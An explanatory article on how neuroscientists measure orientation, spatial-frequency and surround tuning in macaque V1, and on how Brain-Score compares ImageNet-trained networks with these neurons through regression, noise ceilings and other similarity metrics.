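# Can ImageNet-trained convolutional networks explain the tuning of neurons in primate V1? What Brain-Score and similar benchmarks measure

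## What is tuning in V1, and what kind of network is being compared with it?

Primary visual cortex (V1), at the back of the head, is the first area of the cerebral cortex to receive signals from the eyes. These signals travel from the retina along the optic nerve and through a relay in the thalamus, the lateral geniculate nucleus. V1 sends signals on to further visual areas, including a chain called the ventral stream, which supports object recognition. Neuroscientists have recorded from V1 for more than sixty years, mostly in cats and macaque monkeys, and it is the best-studied area of the primate brain. A neuron's tuning is its selectivity for particular stimuli. A typical V1 neuron is tuned to orientation, so it fires when a bar or edge of a particular orientation falls on one small patch of the visual field, and fires much less when the bar turns away from that orientation.

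Artificial neural networks trained to name the objects in photographs contain units with tuning similar to that of V1 neurons, although no brain data went into them. Because of this similarity, researchers treat the networks as candidate models of visual cortex and rank them by how closely they match V1, most publicly on a platform called Brain-Score. It is hard to judge how much such a match explains without knowing what the physiologists measured.

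### Recording from single neurons

To record from a neuron, a physiologist lowers a fine metal electrode, insulated except at its tip, into the cortex of an animal facing a screen. When the tip is close enough to a cell, it picks up the cell's spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons use to signal to one another. The physiologist shows patterns on the screen and counts the spikes, so "response" in most of what follows means spikes per second.

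In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were showing cats small round spots, which strongly activate cells in the retina, but the cells in the cortex did not respond. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of the period, tells how they had spent hours on one cell when they slid a black dot into the projecting instrument and the cell "went off like a machine gun". The cell was responding to the faint straight shadow of the glass slide's edge, not to the dot, because the shadow moved across the retina at the angle that activated the cell.

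Four years later Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, described 303 cortical cells. They defined a cell's receptive field as the region of the retina or visual field where stimulation can influence its firing, and they sorted most receptive fields into two kinds. A simple cell's field had separate excitatory and inhibitory regions side by side, with straight, parallel borders. The effects of light added up within a region, and the two types of region opposed each other, so diffuse light over the whole field had almost no effect. From a map of the regions, they could usually predict roughly how the cell would respond to any shape. The best stationary stimulus for many of these cells was a slit that just filled the central region. Turning the slit by more than 5 to 10° usually reduced the response sharply.

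They counted 233 simple cells, though they had studied half of them mainly with moving stimuli and were less sure of those cells' maps. The other 70 cells were complex. Small spots drove these cells weakly or gave mixed responses everywhere, and no map predicted how they would respond to a larger shape. One complex cell responded to a horizontal slit, and the slit's exact position within a field 3° across mattered little. Complex cells share simple cells' selectivity for orientation but not their sensitivity to exact position.

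Later physiologists working on macaques mostly replaced slits with gratings. A sinusoidal grating is a pattern of light and dark stripes whose brightness varies as a sine wave. It drifts across the receptive field, and the experimenter can vary its orientation, stripe width, contrast and size separately. Most of the typical values below come from three such studies in anaesthetised or otherwise immobile macaques. Their samples leave out cells that barely responded, and the electrodes isolated cells roughly one at a time. Probes with many recording sites have since made sampling faster. *Comparison of orientation encoding across layers within single columns of primate V1* draws on 661 neurons from only two monkeys, each tested with gratings drifting in 36 directions.

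### The measures of tuning

An orientation tuning curve plots a neuron's mean firing rate against the orientation of a grating, with the grating's other properties fixed at values to which the neuron responds well. The orientation at the peak is the preferred orientation. Physiologists commonly use two measures of how selective a neuron is for orientation, and these can give conflicting results.

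The half-bandwidth measures the width of the tuning curve near its peak. It is half the angle between the two orientations, one on each side of the peak, at which the response falls to 1/√2 (about 71%) of its maximum. *Orientation Selectivity in Macaque V1* (Ringach, Shapley and Hawken, 2002) reports a median half-bandwidth of 23.5° for 308 neurons with receptive fields 1 to 6° from the centre of gaze.

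Circular variance depends on the whole curve. If rₖ is the response to a grating at angle θₖ, and the angles are evenly spaced,

CV = 1 − √[(Σ rₖ cos 2θₖ)² + (Σ rₖ sin 2θₖ)²] / Σ rₖ

One can picture each response as an arrow whose length is the firing rate and whose direction is twice the stimulus angle. Doubling the angle makes the arrows for 0° and 180° point the same way, since gratings at those angles have the same orientation. The formula adds the arrows end to end and compares the length of the result with the total length of all the arrows. Lower circular variance means sharper selectivity. It is 1 for a neuron that responds equally to every orientation, because the arrows cancel, and 0 for a neuron that responds to only one.

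A neuron whose response is cos²θ responds with 1, ½, 0 and ½ at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°. After the angles are doubled, the arrows for 45° and 135° point in opposite directions and cancel. The arrow for 90° has no length, so only the arrow of length 1 remains. The responses sum to 2, so the circular variance is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. Finer steps give the same answer, and a shortcut from Ringach and colleagues shows why. If the fitted tuning curve is A + B cos 2(θ − θ_pref), where θ_pref is the preferred orientation, the circular variance is 1 − B/(2A). Since cos²θ equals ½ + ½ cos 2θ, both A and B are ½, and the formula gives 0.5.

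Adding a constant response of ¼ at every orientation raises A to ¾ and the circular variance from 0.5 to 0.67, but it raises the half-bandwidth only from about 33° to 37°. V1 neurons differ from one another in much this way. Ringach and colleagues found pairs of cells with nearly identical peaks but very different circular variances, because one cell in each pair kept firing at all orientations, on what they called a plateau. The median circular variance in their sample was 0.61, with values spread broadly between 0 and 1, and in every layer of V1 at least a quarter of the cells exceeded 0.65. The textbook picture of V1 as a sheet of sharply selective edge detectors is therefore only partly right, and a model whose units were all sharply selective would match V1 poorly.

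The same formulas work on artificial units, and *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway* applies them to a model network. Ringach and colleagues computed circular variance from the raw firing rate, without subtracting the rate at which the neuron fires to a blank screen. Adding a constant to every response changes the circular variance, so anyone applying the formula to a network unit has to decide what that unit's resting rate is.

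Spatial frequency is the number of light–dark cycles that fit into one degree of visual angle, so fine stripes have a high spatial frequency. The preferred spatial frequency is the one at the peak of the tuning curve. Bandwidth is the distance between the two half-height points, in octaves, where one octave is a doubling:

bandwidth = log₂(f_high / f_low)

De Valois, Albrecht and Thorell (1982), in *Spatial Frequency Selectivity of Cells in Macaque Visual Cortex*, illustrate this with a cell whose sensitivity peaks at 50 for 7 cycles per degree and falls to 25 at 5 and at 10 cycles per degree. Its bandwidth is log₂(10/5), or one octave. The median bandwidth was 1.4 octaves for simple cells and 1.5 for complex cells. Near the centre of gaze, preferred frequencies ranged from 0.5 to 15 cycles per degree, even among cells with receptive fields in the same part of the visual field. Sensitivity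 here means contrast sensitivity, found by measuring how much contrast the cell needed to reach a fixed response. De Valois and colleagues complained that earlier studies that instead measured responses at one fixed contrast were hard to compare with measurements of perception.

The F1/F0 ratio, or modulation ratio, measures the difference between simple and complex cells. As a grating drifts, a simple cell fires when a light bar crosses its excitatory region and stops when a dark bar does, while a complex cell raises its firing rate and keeps it roughly constant. F1 is the amplitude of the sine wave that best fits the response at the grating's drift frequency, and F0 is the mean response. A ratio above 1 conventionally marks a simple cell. A cell that followed the grating perfectly but could not fire at a negative rate would produce a sine wave with its lower half cut off. If that wave has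 a peak of 1, its mean is 1/π and its first harmonic has an amplitude of 1/2, which gives a ratio of π/2, or about 1.57.

After subtracting the activity in trials without a pattern, De Valois and colleagues found one cluster of cells around 1.57 and another around 0.5, with 61% of 343 cells above 1. They took the two clusters as evidence of two discrete types. Ringach and colleagues also saw two clusters but drew a weaker conclusion, because cells that vary continuously can still form two clusters once their inputs have passed through a spike threshold. The proportions are also uncertain. Hubel and Wiesel's work in monkeys in the 1960s had found far more complex cells than simple ones, and De Valois and colleagues suggested that the difference might come from the method of classification, the electrodes, or the distance from the centre of gaze.

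For size, the standard experiment centres a round patch of grating on the receptive field and enlarges it step by step. The response climbs, reaches a maximum and then, in most cells, declines. Cavanaugh, Bair and Movshon (2002), in *Nature and Interaction of Signals From the Receptive Field Center and Surround*, defined the grating summation field as the smallest patch diameter that gives at least 95% of the maximum response. The decline beyond it is surround suppression, and the surround suppression index expresses it as a fraction:

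SI = (R_opt − R_supp) / R_opt

where R_opt is the maximum response and R_supp the response to the largest patches. A neuron that fires 50 spikes per second to its best patch and 31 to a very large one has an index of 0.38, which happens to be the average over their 305 neurons. In the group nearest the centre of gaze, the summation field averaged 0.8° across and the suppressive surround 2.5°. These sizes depend on the method. When the same physiologists outlined receptive fields by hand with bars of light, the outlines came to only about half the diameter of the summation field.

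The texture modulation index compares two kinds of complicated image. One is a synthetic texture with the statistics of a natural surface such as bark or gravel. The other is noise with the same overall content of orientations and spatial frequencies but none of the texture's further structure. The index is

TMI = (R_texture − R_noise) / (R_texture + R_noise)

so responses of 30 and 20 spikes per second give 0.2. V1 neurons tend to respond about equally to the two, which puts their average near zero, whereas neurons in V2, the next visual area, tend to respond more to the texture. A model of V1 therefore does well on this measure by lacking a sensitivity.

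### The classical V1 model

Long before anyone trained a network on photographs, vision scientists had written these findings down as a model that takes an image and returns a firing rate. It starts with a Gabor filter, a striped pattern under a smooth window:

G(x, y) = exp(−x²/2σₓ² − y²/2σᵧ²) · cos(2πfx + φ)

Here x runs across the stripes and y along them, f is the spatial frequency, φ is the phase (where the light and dark stripes sit under the window), and σₓ and σᵧ set the window's width and length. Rotating the axes can give the filter any orientation. The positive stripes represent a simple cell's excitatory regions, and the negative stripes represent its inhibitory ones. Multiplying the filter by the image point by point and adding up the products gives a single number, L.

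A firing rate cannot be negative, so the model of a simple cell sets negative values of L to zero: R = max(0, L). This step, called rectification, also produces the F1/F0 ratio of 1.57 for a drifting grating if the cell has no resting activity.

The model of a complex cell, known as the energy model, uses two Gabor filters with the same position, orientation and frequency whose phases differ by a quarter of a cycle. It squares the two outputs and adds them:

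E = L₁² + L₂²

When a grating drifts past, the two filters give approximately A cos ψ and A sin ψ, where ψ is the grating's phase at that moment and A depends on its orientation, frequency and contrast. The squares sum to A² whatever ψ is (some versions then take the square root). The unit therefore keeps its orientation tuning but loses its sensitivity to the exact position of the stripes. Its F1/F0 ratio is 0, whereas the real complex cells measured by De Valois and colleagues clustered around 0.5.

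Several measures are also related in a Gabor filter. If more stripes fit under the window, the filter becomes more selective for spatial frequency, and usually for orientation too. De Valois and colleagues found a correlation of 0.5 between spatial frequency bandwidth and orientation bandwidth across 168 cells. Cavanaugh and colleagues found that cells whose summation fields spanned more cycles of their preferred grating tended to have narrower frequency bandwidths, with a correlation of −0.40. Neither correlation is strong, but both are in the direction the filter implies. Comparing a network with V1 one property at a time would miss these relationships.

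The last step, present in some versions only, is divisive normalization. It divides each neuron's drive by the pooled activity of other neurons:

Rᵢ = Dᵢ / (σ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ Dⱼ)

Dᵢ is the output of the earlier steps for neuron i (typically squared), the weight wᵢⱼ sets how much each neuron j contributes to the pool, and the constant σ keeps the fraction from becoming very large when the image is nearly blank. If the drive and the pool both grow as the square of the contrast c, then R = c²/(σ + c²), which rises at low contrast and saturates at high contrast, as the responses of real neurons do. The equation also produces surround suppression, because a grating that extends beyond the receptive field increases the pool but not the neuron's own drive, so the response falls.

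Cavanaugh and colleagues tested whether the surround really divides. They varied the contrast of a central patch and of a surrounding ring independently in 66 neurons and fitted two divisive models and one subtractive model. The subtractive model was the best of the three for fewer than a quarter of the neurons, although its average error was not much larger than that of the others (2.38, against 2.15 and 2.24). They had a second clue. Of 106 neurons with enough resting activity to tell, large gratings pushed only two below their resting rate, which is what one would expect of a surround that scales the response down and does not subtract from it. They then wrote the response to a patch of diameter x as

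R(x) = a·C(x) / (1 + b·S(x))

where C and S are the squared activities of a narrow centre and a wider surround, each with a bell-shaped profile of sensitivity, and a and b are their gains. This is a special case of the normalization equation. It also accounts for an odd finding, that V1 neurons respond best to larger patches when contrast is low: the gains change with contrast while the widths of the centre and surround stay fixed.

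The classical model has no single standard version. Researchers have to choose the orientations, frequencies and sizes of its filters, and whether to include normalization. These choices considerably affect how well the model does in comparisons with networks.

### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network also begins with filters, but nobody designs them. *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* (Cadena, Denfield and colleagues, 2019) compared monkey V1 with VGG-19, a convenient example because its structure is simple. Each filter in VGG-19's first layer is a grid of weights covering 3 × 3 pixels in the three colour channels. The network multiplies the filter with one patch of the image, sums the products, then moves the same filter along by a pixel and repeats this until it has covered the image. The results form a new image, called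 a feature map, and each value in it is a unit. The first layer has 64 filters, so it produces 64 feature maps.

A filter applies the same weights at every position in the image, so all the units in one feature map have the same tuning and differ only in the position of their receptive fields, apart from effects at the image border. A layer with millions of units may have only 64 kinds of tuning, or 256 in a deeper layer. Cortex has no mechanism for copying weights like this, though it does have neurons with similar tuning at many places in the visual field.

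The filter outputs are then rectified, as in the model of a simple cell. At five points, VGG-19 also pools the outputs by keeping the largest of each four neighbouring values, which halves the map's width and height. Pooling makes the output less sensitive to small shifts of the image. This is somewhat like the energy model, except that the energy model sums squares instead of taking a maximum over positions. The next layer applies its own filters to the pooled maps, and the process continues through 16 convolutional layers. VGG-19 has no connections between units in the same layer or back from later layers, though V1 has many of both. It also has no divisive normalization.

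Receptive fields grow with depth, since each unit combines units that already cover several pixels. In VGG-19, a unit in the first layer covers 3 pixels across, and units in the next four layers cover 5, 10, 14 and 24. A digital image has no inherent size in the visual field, so the experimenter assigns it one in degrees, called the network's field of view. Cadena and colleagues set the field of view to about 6.4° for a 224-pixel input, which made the 24-pixel receptive fields 0.68° across, close to what they expected of their V1 neurons. In a control experiment they set it to 9.55°, which made the same receptive fields about 1° across. The experimenter also has to choose which layer to compare with V1. V1 is the third stage of visual processing, after the retina and the thalamus, but the network's layers don't correspond to these stages unless a researcher decides that they do.

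The weights start out random and get their final values from training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The version that most of these networks use has more than a million images in 1,000 categories. The training procedure repeatedly runs a batch of photographs through the network, compares the outputs with the labels, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the correct labels more probable. Training does not use gratings or recordings from neurons.

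In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the annual ImageNet competition by a wide margin with a network of this kind, now known as AlexNet. Its first layer has 96 filters of 11 × 11 pixels, large enough to view as small pictures. Many are striped patches that fade towards the edges, with various orientations and spatial frequencies, and are hard to tell from Gabor filters by eye. Others are blobs of colour. The resemblance to V1 was obvious to anyone who knew the physiology, and it helped prompt the systematic comparisons that followed. It is weak evidence on its own, because a picture of a filter shows only the linear part of one layer and not how rectification, pooling and later layers change the response.

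### Three senses of "explain"

Researchers who say a network explains V1 can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

Saying that a network explains V1 tuning may mean that it predicts neurons' responses. To test this, researchers show the same images to a monkey and to the network, fit a weighted combination of network units to each neuron's responses, and measure how well the fit predicts responses to images not used in fitting. This measure is called neural predictivity. Success means that the layer contains the information needed to predict the neuron, in a form that a weighted combination can extract. No single unit has to behave like the neuron, because the fit may combine hundreds of units whose tuning is quite different from the neuron's.

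People who say a network explains V1 tuning may mean that the network reproduces it. To test this, researchers repeat physiology experiments on the network's units, using the same stimuli, such as gratings, and check whether measures such as circular variance and suppression index are distributed as they are in macaque V1. This test is stricter in one way than tests that fit the units' responses to those of neurons, because it allows no such fitting. It is also looser in one way, because two populations can have the same histogram of circular variance and respond quite differently to a photograph.

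Or they may mean that the network shows why V1 is tuned as it is. The classical model cannot show this, because people chose its Gabor filters, often with parameters copied from recorded cells, so its agreement with the tuning data is partly built in. A network trained on object labels could in principle show it. If V1-like tuning appears in a network trained only to recognise objects, perhaps V1 is tuned that way because the tuning serves recognition. Cadena and colleagues interpret their results as support for explaining early visual cortex by such high-level goals. They call these networks goal-driven, as opposed to data-driven networks, whose weights are fitted directly to neural recordings. A data-driven network may predict V1 very well, but its training doesn't explain why the neurons are tuned that way.

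The argument from goals holds only if the tuning also depends on the goal, and there was reason to doubt this well before AlexNet. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field obtained Gabor-like filters from an algorithm that used no labels and was optimized only to describe patches of natural images with as few active units as possible. If quite different goals lead to the same filters, finding those filters in an ImageNet network is weak evidence that V1 is tuned for object recognition.

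## What does Brain-Score measure in V1?

Brain-Score tests whether a network predicts the responses of V1 neurons and whether its units have similar tuning. It does not test why V1 is tuned as it is. The prediction score depends on many choices about images, layers, regression and noise correction. One of these choices, whether to take a square root, can change the published score by a third.

### From object recognition to V1

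Brain-Score began as a ranking of object-recognition networks and did not include V1. In September 2018, Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues published *Brain-Score*, which tested how well dozens of ImageNet networks predicted the responses of 88 neurons in V4, an area midway along the ventral stream, and 168 in inferior temporal cortex (IT), near its end. They also compared each network's pattern of errors in naming objects with that of 1,472 people. A network's overall score was the mean of its V4, IT and behavioral scores. It rose with ImageNet accuracy up to about 70%, but the relationship was weak above that. They concluded that better object recognition alone would no longer make networks more like the brain, and put the scoring system online for anyone to use.

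*Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) describes a version of Brain-Score that added a score for the timing of responses in IT but still had no V1 benchmark. Brain-Score included V1 by the winter of 2021–22. *Joint rotational invariance and adversarial training of a dual-stream Transformer* (2022) describes an entry in a four-month competition whose 33 benchmarks covered V1, V2, V4, IT and human behaviour.

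Between those two versions, Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues made the general case for the platform in *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence* (2020). They argued that vision scientists had cut the visual system into small problems, each with its own simple model, and kept putting off joining them up. Modellers had no easy way to find out whether a new idea beat older models on all the relevant data, so most defined a narrower problem and tested the idea there. They proposed turning experiments into benchmarks, each with a dataset, the steps for repeating the experiment on a network, and a metric for comparing the results. Every model would then be tested on every benchmark. They acknowledged that some of their colleagues think it is too early for this, because nobody understands the separate parts well enough yet.

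The proposed rules are awkward for anyone interested mainly in V1, because they favour object recognisers whose early layers also serve as models of V1. A model has to take images as input, consist of parts that approximate neurons, and be able to do the same visual tasks as the animals and people in the experiments. Hand-designed models are allowed if they follow the interface, but a model of V1 alone can't name objects or predict activity in IT.

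Since the 2.0 update, Brain-Score has consisted of plugins. Its *Source code for brainscore_vision* registers data sets, metrics, benchmarks and other items, and loads them by name. One benchmark added in 2026 has four short files: one registers its name, one defines the experiment, one lists facts such as the number of images, and one contains tests. Adding a benchmark is therefore fairly easy, but leaderboard averages can change when the set of benchmarks changes, even if the models stay the same.

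### Turning a network into a model of V1

Brain-Score will not score a model until it has a layer assigned to V1 and a field of view.

Brain-Score's BrainModel interface lets a benchmark treat the network much like an animal in an experiment. The benchmark calls the function `start_recording` with a region, such as V1, and a time window in milliseconds. It then calls `look_at` with a list of images and a number of repetitions, and gets back a table with one response per image and unit. A network with no randomness gives the same response every time, so it can process each image once regardless of the number of repetitions.

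According to Brain-Score's *Developer Clarifications*, the software chooses a layer for each brain region by scoring the model's layers on the public version of a benchmark, and it keeps the private version for the final score. BERG's *brainscore_vision*, which documents a toolkit for simulating neural responses with Brain-Score models, instead describes the submitter as choosing the layer that best predicts each region. Under both descriptions, the "V1 layer" is the layer that predicts V1 best. It need not be an early layer or come before the V4 layer.

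Anyone can run the public benchmarks on their own computer. To get the full set of scores, they have to submit the model through the website, and Brain-Score does not release the private data. Schrimpf and colleagues worried in 2020 that modellers would otherwise tune their networks to the benchmarks, and they suggested further safeguards, including a limit on how often one person could request scores.

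The field of view is a single number for the whole model, for example 8°, so the submitter can't choose one value to suit V1 and another to suit IT. The value matters a great deal in V1 because it determines each filter's preferred spatial frequency in cycles per degree. If 224 pixels cover 8°, there are 28 pixels per degree, and a filter that prefers stripes repeating every 7 pixels has a preferred spatial frequency of 4 cycles per degree. With a field of view of 4°, the same filter prefers 8 cycles per degree.

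### The leaderboard

The two kinds of V1 benchmark are neural predictivity and property scores. Property scores compare the distributions of tuning properties in a layer with those in V1. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports that the platform had 241 models in mid-2024, but only 88 had a score on every benchmark that counts towards the ranking. The best neural scores, averaged over the four brain regions, were about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is meant to be a perfect match. Among the 88 fully scored models, scores for V1 were distributed much like those for V4 and IT, while scores for V2 were much lower.

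Convolutional networks no longer lead the neural ranking. In September 2026, *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) identified the top model as a vision transformer with 86 million parameters. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and combines information from all of them at every layer, so unlike a convolutional network, it does not have to build up from small receptive fields. However, a model can have the highest neural average without being the best on V1.

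Researchers also use the benchmarks outside the leaderboard. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024) evaluated more than 600 models, trained under controlled conditions, on V1, V2, V4, IT and behaviour. Controlled training makes it easier to tell what caused a difference in score than it is on the leaderboard, where two models may differ in architecture, training images and training method at once.

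### The recordings

The neural predictivity benchmark for V1 uses recordings that Jeremy Freeman, Corey Ziemba and colleagues published in 2013. They recorded from 102 neurons in macaque V1 and 103 in V2, and showed each image 20 times. The images were synthetic textures and matched noise, which the texture modulation index compares. Brain-Score keeps 315 of the images in its private set.

*Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (2023) describes the standard processing. The software counts each neuron's spikes in bins of 10 milliseconds, from 50 to 150 milliseconds after the image appears, and averages the counts over the 20 repetitions. (For V4 and IT, the window is 70 to 170 milliseconds.) For the private set, the result is a table of 315 images by 102 neurons.

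These images contain no objects or scenes. To do well on this benchmark, a network needs to represent which orientations and spatial frequencies are present and where the light and dark parts fall. It probably doesn't need to represent the textures' further structure, since V1's average texture modulation index is near zero. A good score does not guarantee good predictions of V1's responses to photographs.

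### From network units to a correlation

The software runs the same images through the network and records the response of every unit in the V1 layer. The first layer of VGG-19, for example, has about 3.2 million units. In the 2018 version, Schrimpf and colleagues first reduced each layer to 1,000 numbers per image with principal components analysis, which finds the combinations of units that vary most. They chose these combinations using 1,000 ImageNet photographs, not the benchmark images.

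Even 1,000 numbers are too many for ordinary regression on 315 images, because with more predictors than images the regression can fit the training responses exactly, noise included. Brain-Score uses partial least squares regression with 25 components instead. Let X be the table of network responses, with a row for each image. The method first finds the weights w₁, with a total length of 1, for which the combination

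t₁ = Xw₁

covaries most strongly with a combination of the neurons' responses. It removes from X whatever t₁ accounts for, then searches what is left for the next component, and so on up to t₂₅. The predicted response of neuron n, apart from a constant, is

ŷₙ = b₁ₙt₁ + b₂ₙt₂ + … + b₂₅ₙt₂₅

All 102 neurons share the 25 components, but each has its own coefficients b. Since every component is a weighted sum of units, each neuron's predicted response is too. Restricting the number of components keeps the regression from fitting noise. *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (2023) points out that partial least squares with all its components is the same as ordinary least squares.

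The software repeats the fit ten times in a 10-fold cross-validation. Each time it fits the weights on nine-tenths of the images, about 283 of the 315, and predicts the responses to the other 32 or so. For each neuron it then computes the Pearson correlation between the measured responses yᵢ and the predicted responses ŷᵢ, where a bar marks a mean over the test images:

r = Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)(ŷᵢ − ŷ̄) / √[Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² · Σ(ŷᵢ − ŷ̄)²]

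Correlation does not depend on scale or offset. If a network predicted half the true firing rate for every image, its correlation would still be 1. Correlation is also noisy with only 32 images. If the true correlation is 0.45, the standard error for one neuron in one fold is about 0.14.

Finally, the software takes the median correlation over neurons and averages the medians over the ten folds. Schrimpf and colleagues chose the median because the correlations are not normally distributed. The median is robust to a few odd neurons, but the score also would not change if a network's predictions for the worst-predicted third of the neurons became much worse.

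### The noise ceiling

A neuron's response to the same image varies from one repetition to the next. Averaging 20 repetitions reduces this variation but does not remove it, and no model that sees only the image can predict the remainder. The noise ceiling is an estimate of how well a model could do given this limit.

To estimate it, the software splits the repetitions of each image into two halves, averages each half, and correlates the two sets of averages across images. Suppose this split-half correlation is 0.60. It describes the reliability of averages over 10 repetitions, and the benchmark uses averages over 20, which are more reliable. The Spearman-Brown formula, which two psychologists published separately in 1910 for use with mental tests, makes the adjustment:

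ρ = 2r_half / (1 + r_half) = 1.20 / 1.60 = 0.75

Suppose the image-driven part of the neuron's response has a variance of 3, and the noise left after averaging 20 repetitions has a variance of 1. Averaging only 10 repetitions leaves noise with a variance of 2. Two such averages share only the image-driven part, so their correlation is 3/(3 + 2), or 0.60. In the full 20-repetition average, the image-driven share of the variance is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. This share is the reliability, ρ.

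The best correlation a model could achieve is higher than 0.75, because the model's predictions need not be noisy. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) gives the derivation. The ideal model predicts s, the neuron's true mean response to each image. The measured response is y = s + noise, and the noise is unrelated to s, so the covariance of s and y is just the variance of s. The correlation is therefore

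Var(s) / √[Var(s) · Var(y)] = √[Var(s) / Var(y)] = √ρ

or √0.75 ≈ 0.87 in the example. The reliability is a correlation between two noisy measurements. The ceiling for a model involves only one noisy measurement, which is where the square root comes from.

Brain-Score appears to divide by the reliability rather than its square root. Schrimpf and colleagues described the neural ceiling in 2018 as the Spearman-Brown-corrected correlation, with no square root. *Source code for brainscore_core.benchmarks*, which Brain-Score's vision and language platforms share, divides a score by its ceiling without taking a root of either. The split-half code in a V4 and IT benchmark that contributors added in 2026 also computes 2r/(1 + r) and takes no root.

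The official instructions include a sample result that shows one more step. For a public IT benchmark, Brain-Score gives a raw correlation of 0.2255, a ceiling of 0.8158 and a final score of 0.0764, which is the square of 0.2255/0.8158. An older copy of the instructions gives 0.4278, 0.7488 and 0.3264, which fit the same rule. Both samples are for IT, but according to *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* the default analysis for the public V1 benchmark is the same, with a noise-corrected squared correlation as its result. The neural predictivity score is therefore

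score = (r / ρ)²

For a raw correlation of 0.45 and a reliability of 0.75, the two possible rules give these results:

| Divisor | Value of divisor | Corrected correlation | Squared | Squared score of an ideal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability, ρ | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 1.33 |
| Square root of reliability, √ρ | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

The squared score is usually read as the share of explainable variance that the model explains, but this is correct only for the lower row. The upper row is larger by a factor of 1/ρ, so it overstates the model's fit more when the recordings are noisier. Brain-Score's *Benchmarks* describes a score of 1 as a match "to ceiling level", but an ideal model would score above 1 under the rule in the upper row.

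Dividing by ρ could be defended on the grounds that the network's predictions are noisy too. For its behavioural score, the 2018 version divided the correlation between network and people by √(r_ss · r_tt), where r_ss is the reliability of the network's output and r_tt is that of the people's. A network without randomness has an r_ss of 1, so the divisor is √r_tt. In neural predictivity, though, the predictions come from weights fitted to noisy recordings, so they contain some noise. If they were exactly as unreliable as the neuron, the divisor would be √(ρ · ρ), which is ρ, but nothing guarantees that they are.

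The choice doesn't change how models rank on the V1 predictivity benchmark. The sample results come from dividing one overall correlation by one overall ceiling, so every model's score on a given benchmark is too high by the same factor. The choice does affect comparisons and averages across benchmarks, because benchmarks with noisier data get larger scores and larger differences between models.

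Other researchers have proposed different corrections. Pospisil and Bair (2021), in *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model*, noted that noise can make a model look poor even when it perfectly explains a neuron's tuning, and that there was no consensus on the least biased way to correct for this. The split-half estimate is also unreliable when the two halves barely correlate. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* mentions about 50 repetitions per image as typical in one monkey laboratory, compared with 20 in the V1 benchmark.

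*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) argues for judging models by a different standard, how well one animal's brain predicts another's. It notes that similarity between brains is typically below the noise ceiling from repeated measurements of the same individual. So a model could fall short of Brain-Score's ceiling and still match one monkey's V1 as well as another monkey's V1 does.

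### Other measures of similarity

Brain-Score's code includes several other metrics, and researchers who compare networks with V1 often use measures that do not involve fitting a regression.

Representational similarity analysis compares images with one another, and then compares the results between network and brain. Let xᵢ be the list of all units' responses to image i. The dissimilarity of images i and j in the network is often

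Dᵢⱼ = 1 − corr(xᵢ, xⱼ)

and the same formula applied to the neurons gives a second table, Eᵢⱼ. The score is the correlation between D and E, often a rank correlation, over all pairs with i < j. With 315 images there are 49,455 pairs. A high score means that images that produce similar patterns of response across the network's units also produce similar patterns across V1 neurons. No unit has to correspond to any particular neuron.

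Centered kernel alignment is a close relative. Let X be the table of network responses and Y the table of neural responses, with one row per image, after subtracting each column's mean. The linear version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of A. The numerator adds up the squared covariances between every unit and every neuron, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. The value stays the same if someone multiplies all the units by the same constant, or rotates the responses by replacing the units with perpendicular mixtures of them. It changes if some units are stretched more than others.

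Matching single units to single neurons is the strictest of these measures about individual tuning. For neuron n, one finds the best unit on the training images and then tests that unit alone:

j*(n) = the unit j with the highest corr(xⱼ, yₙ) on training images

score(n) = corr(x_j*(n), yₙ) on test images

Here xⱼ is the list of unit j's responses to all the images. In this version, two neurons may share a unit. A stricter version pairs each neuron with a different unit to maximize the total correlation.

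These measures can give very different scores for the same layer and neuron. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated units, A with a variance of 100 and B with a variance of 1, and the only recorded neuron behaves exactly like B. Regression and unit matching both predict the neuron perfectly, since they can use B and ignore A. Centered kernel alignment gives about 0.01, because almost all the layer's variance comes from A, which is uncorrelated with the neuron. If the units had equal variances and the neuron responded to A + B, regression would still predict it perfectly, but the best single unit would correlate with it at only 0.71.

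Regression therefore does not penalize a layer for containing units that don't help predict neurons. Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar proposed reverse predictivity, which tests how well neurons predict the network's units, and the 2026 addition to the platform implements it for V4 and IT. A layer full of units unlike anything in the brain would score badly on this test, even if the layer predicted neurons well.

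### From separate benchmarks to one score

Brain-Score's *Integrative Benchmarks* ranks models by their average score across all benchmarks, on the grounds that the best model should explain all the data. Schrimpf and colleagues weighted every benchmark equally in the first version because any other weighting seemed arbitrary. They also suggested a hierarchy for later versions, in which a V1 score would be the mean of scores for properties such as spatial frequency and centre-surround, and each of those would be the mean of more specific scores.

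The platform has since moved towards such a hierarchy. In the current code a benchmark can have a parent, such as V4, and Ahlert and colleagues describe a neural score that is the mean of the V1, V2, V4 and IT scores. The overall score is the mean of the neural and behavioural scores. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) still uses these regional, neural, behavioural and overall scores.

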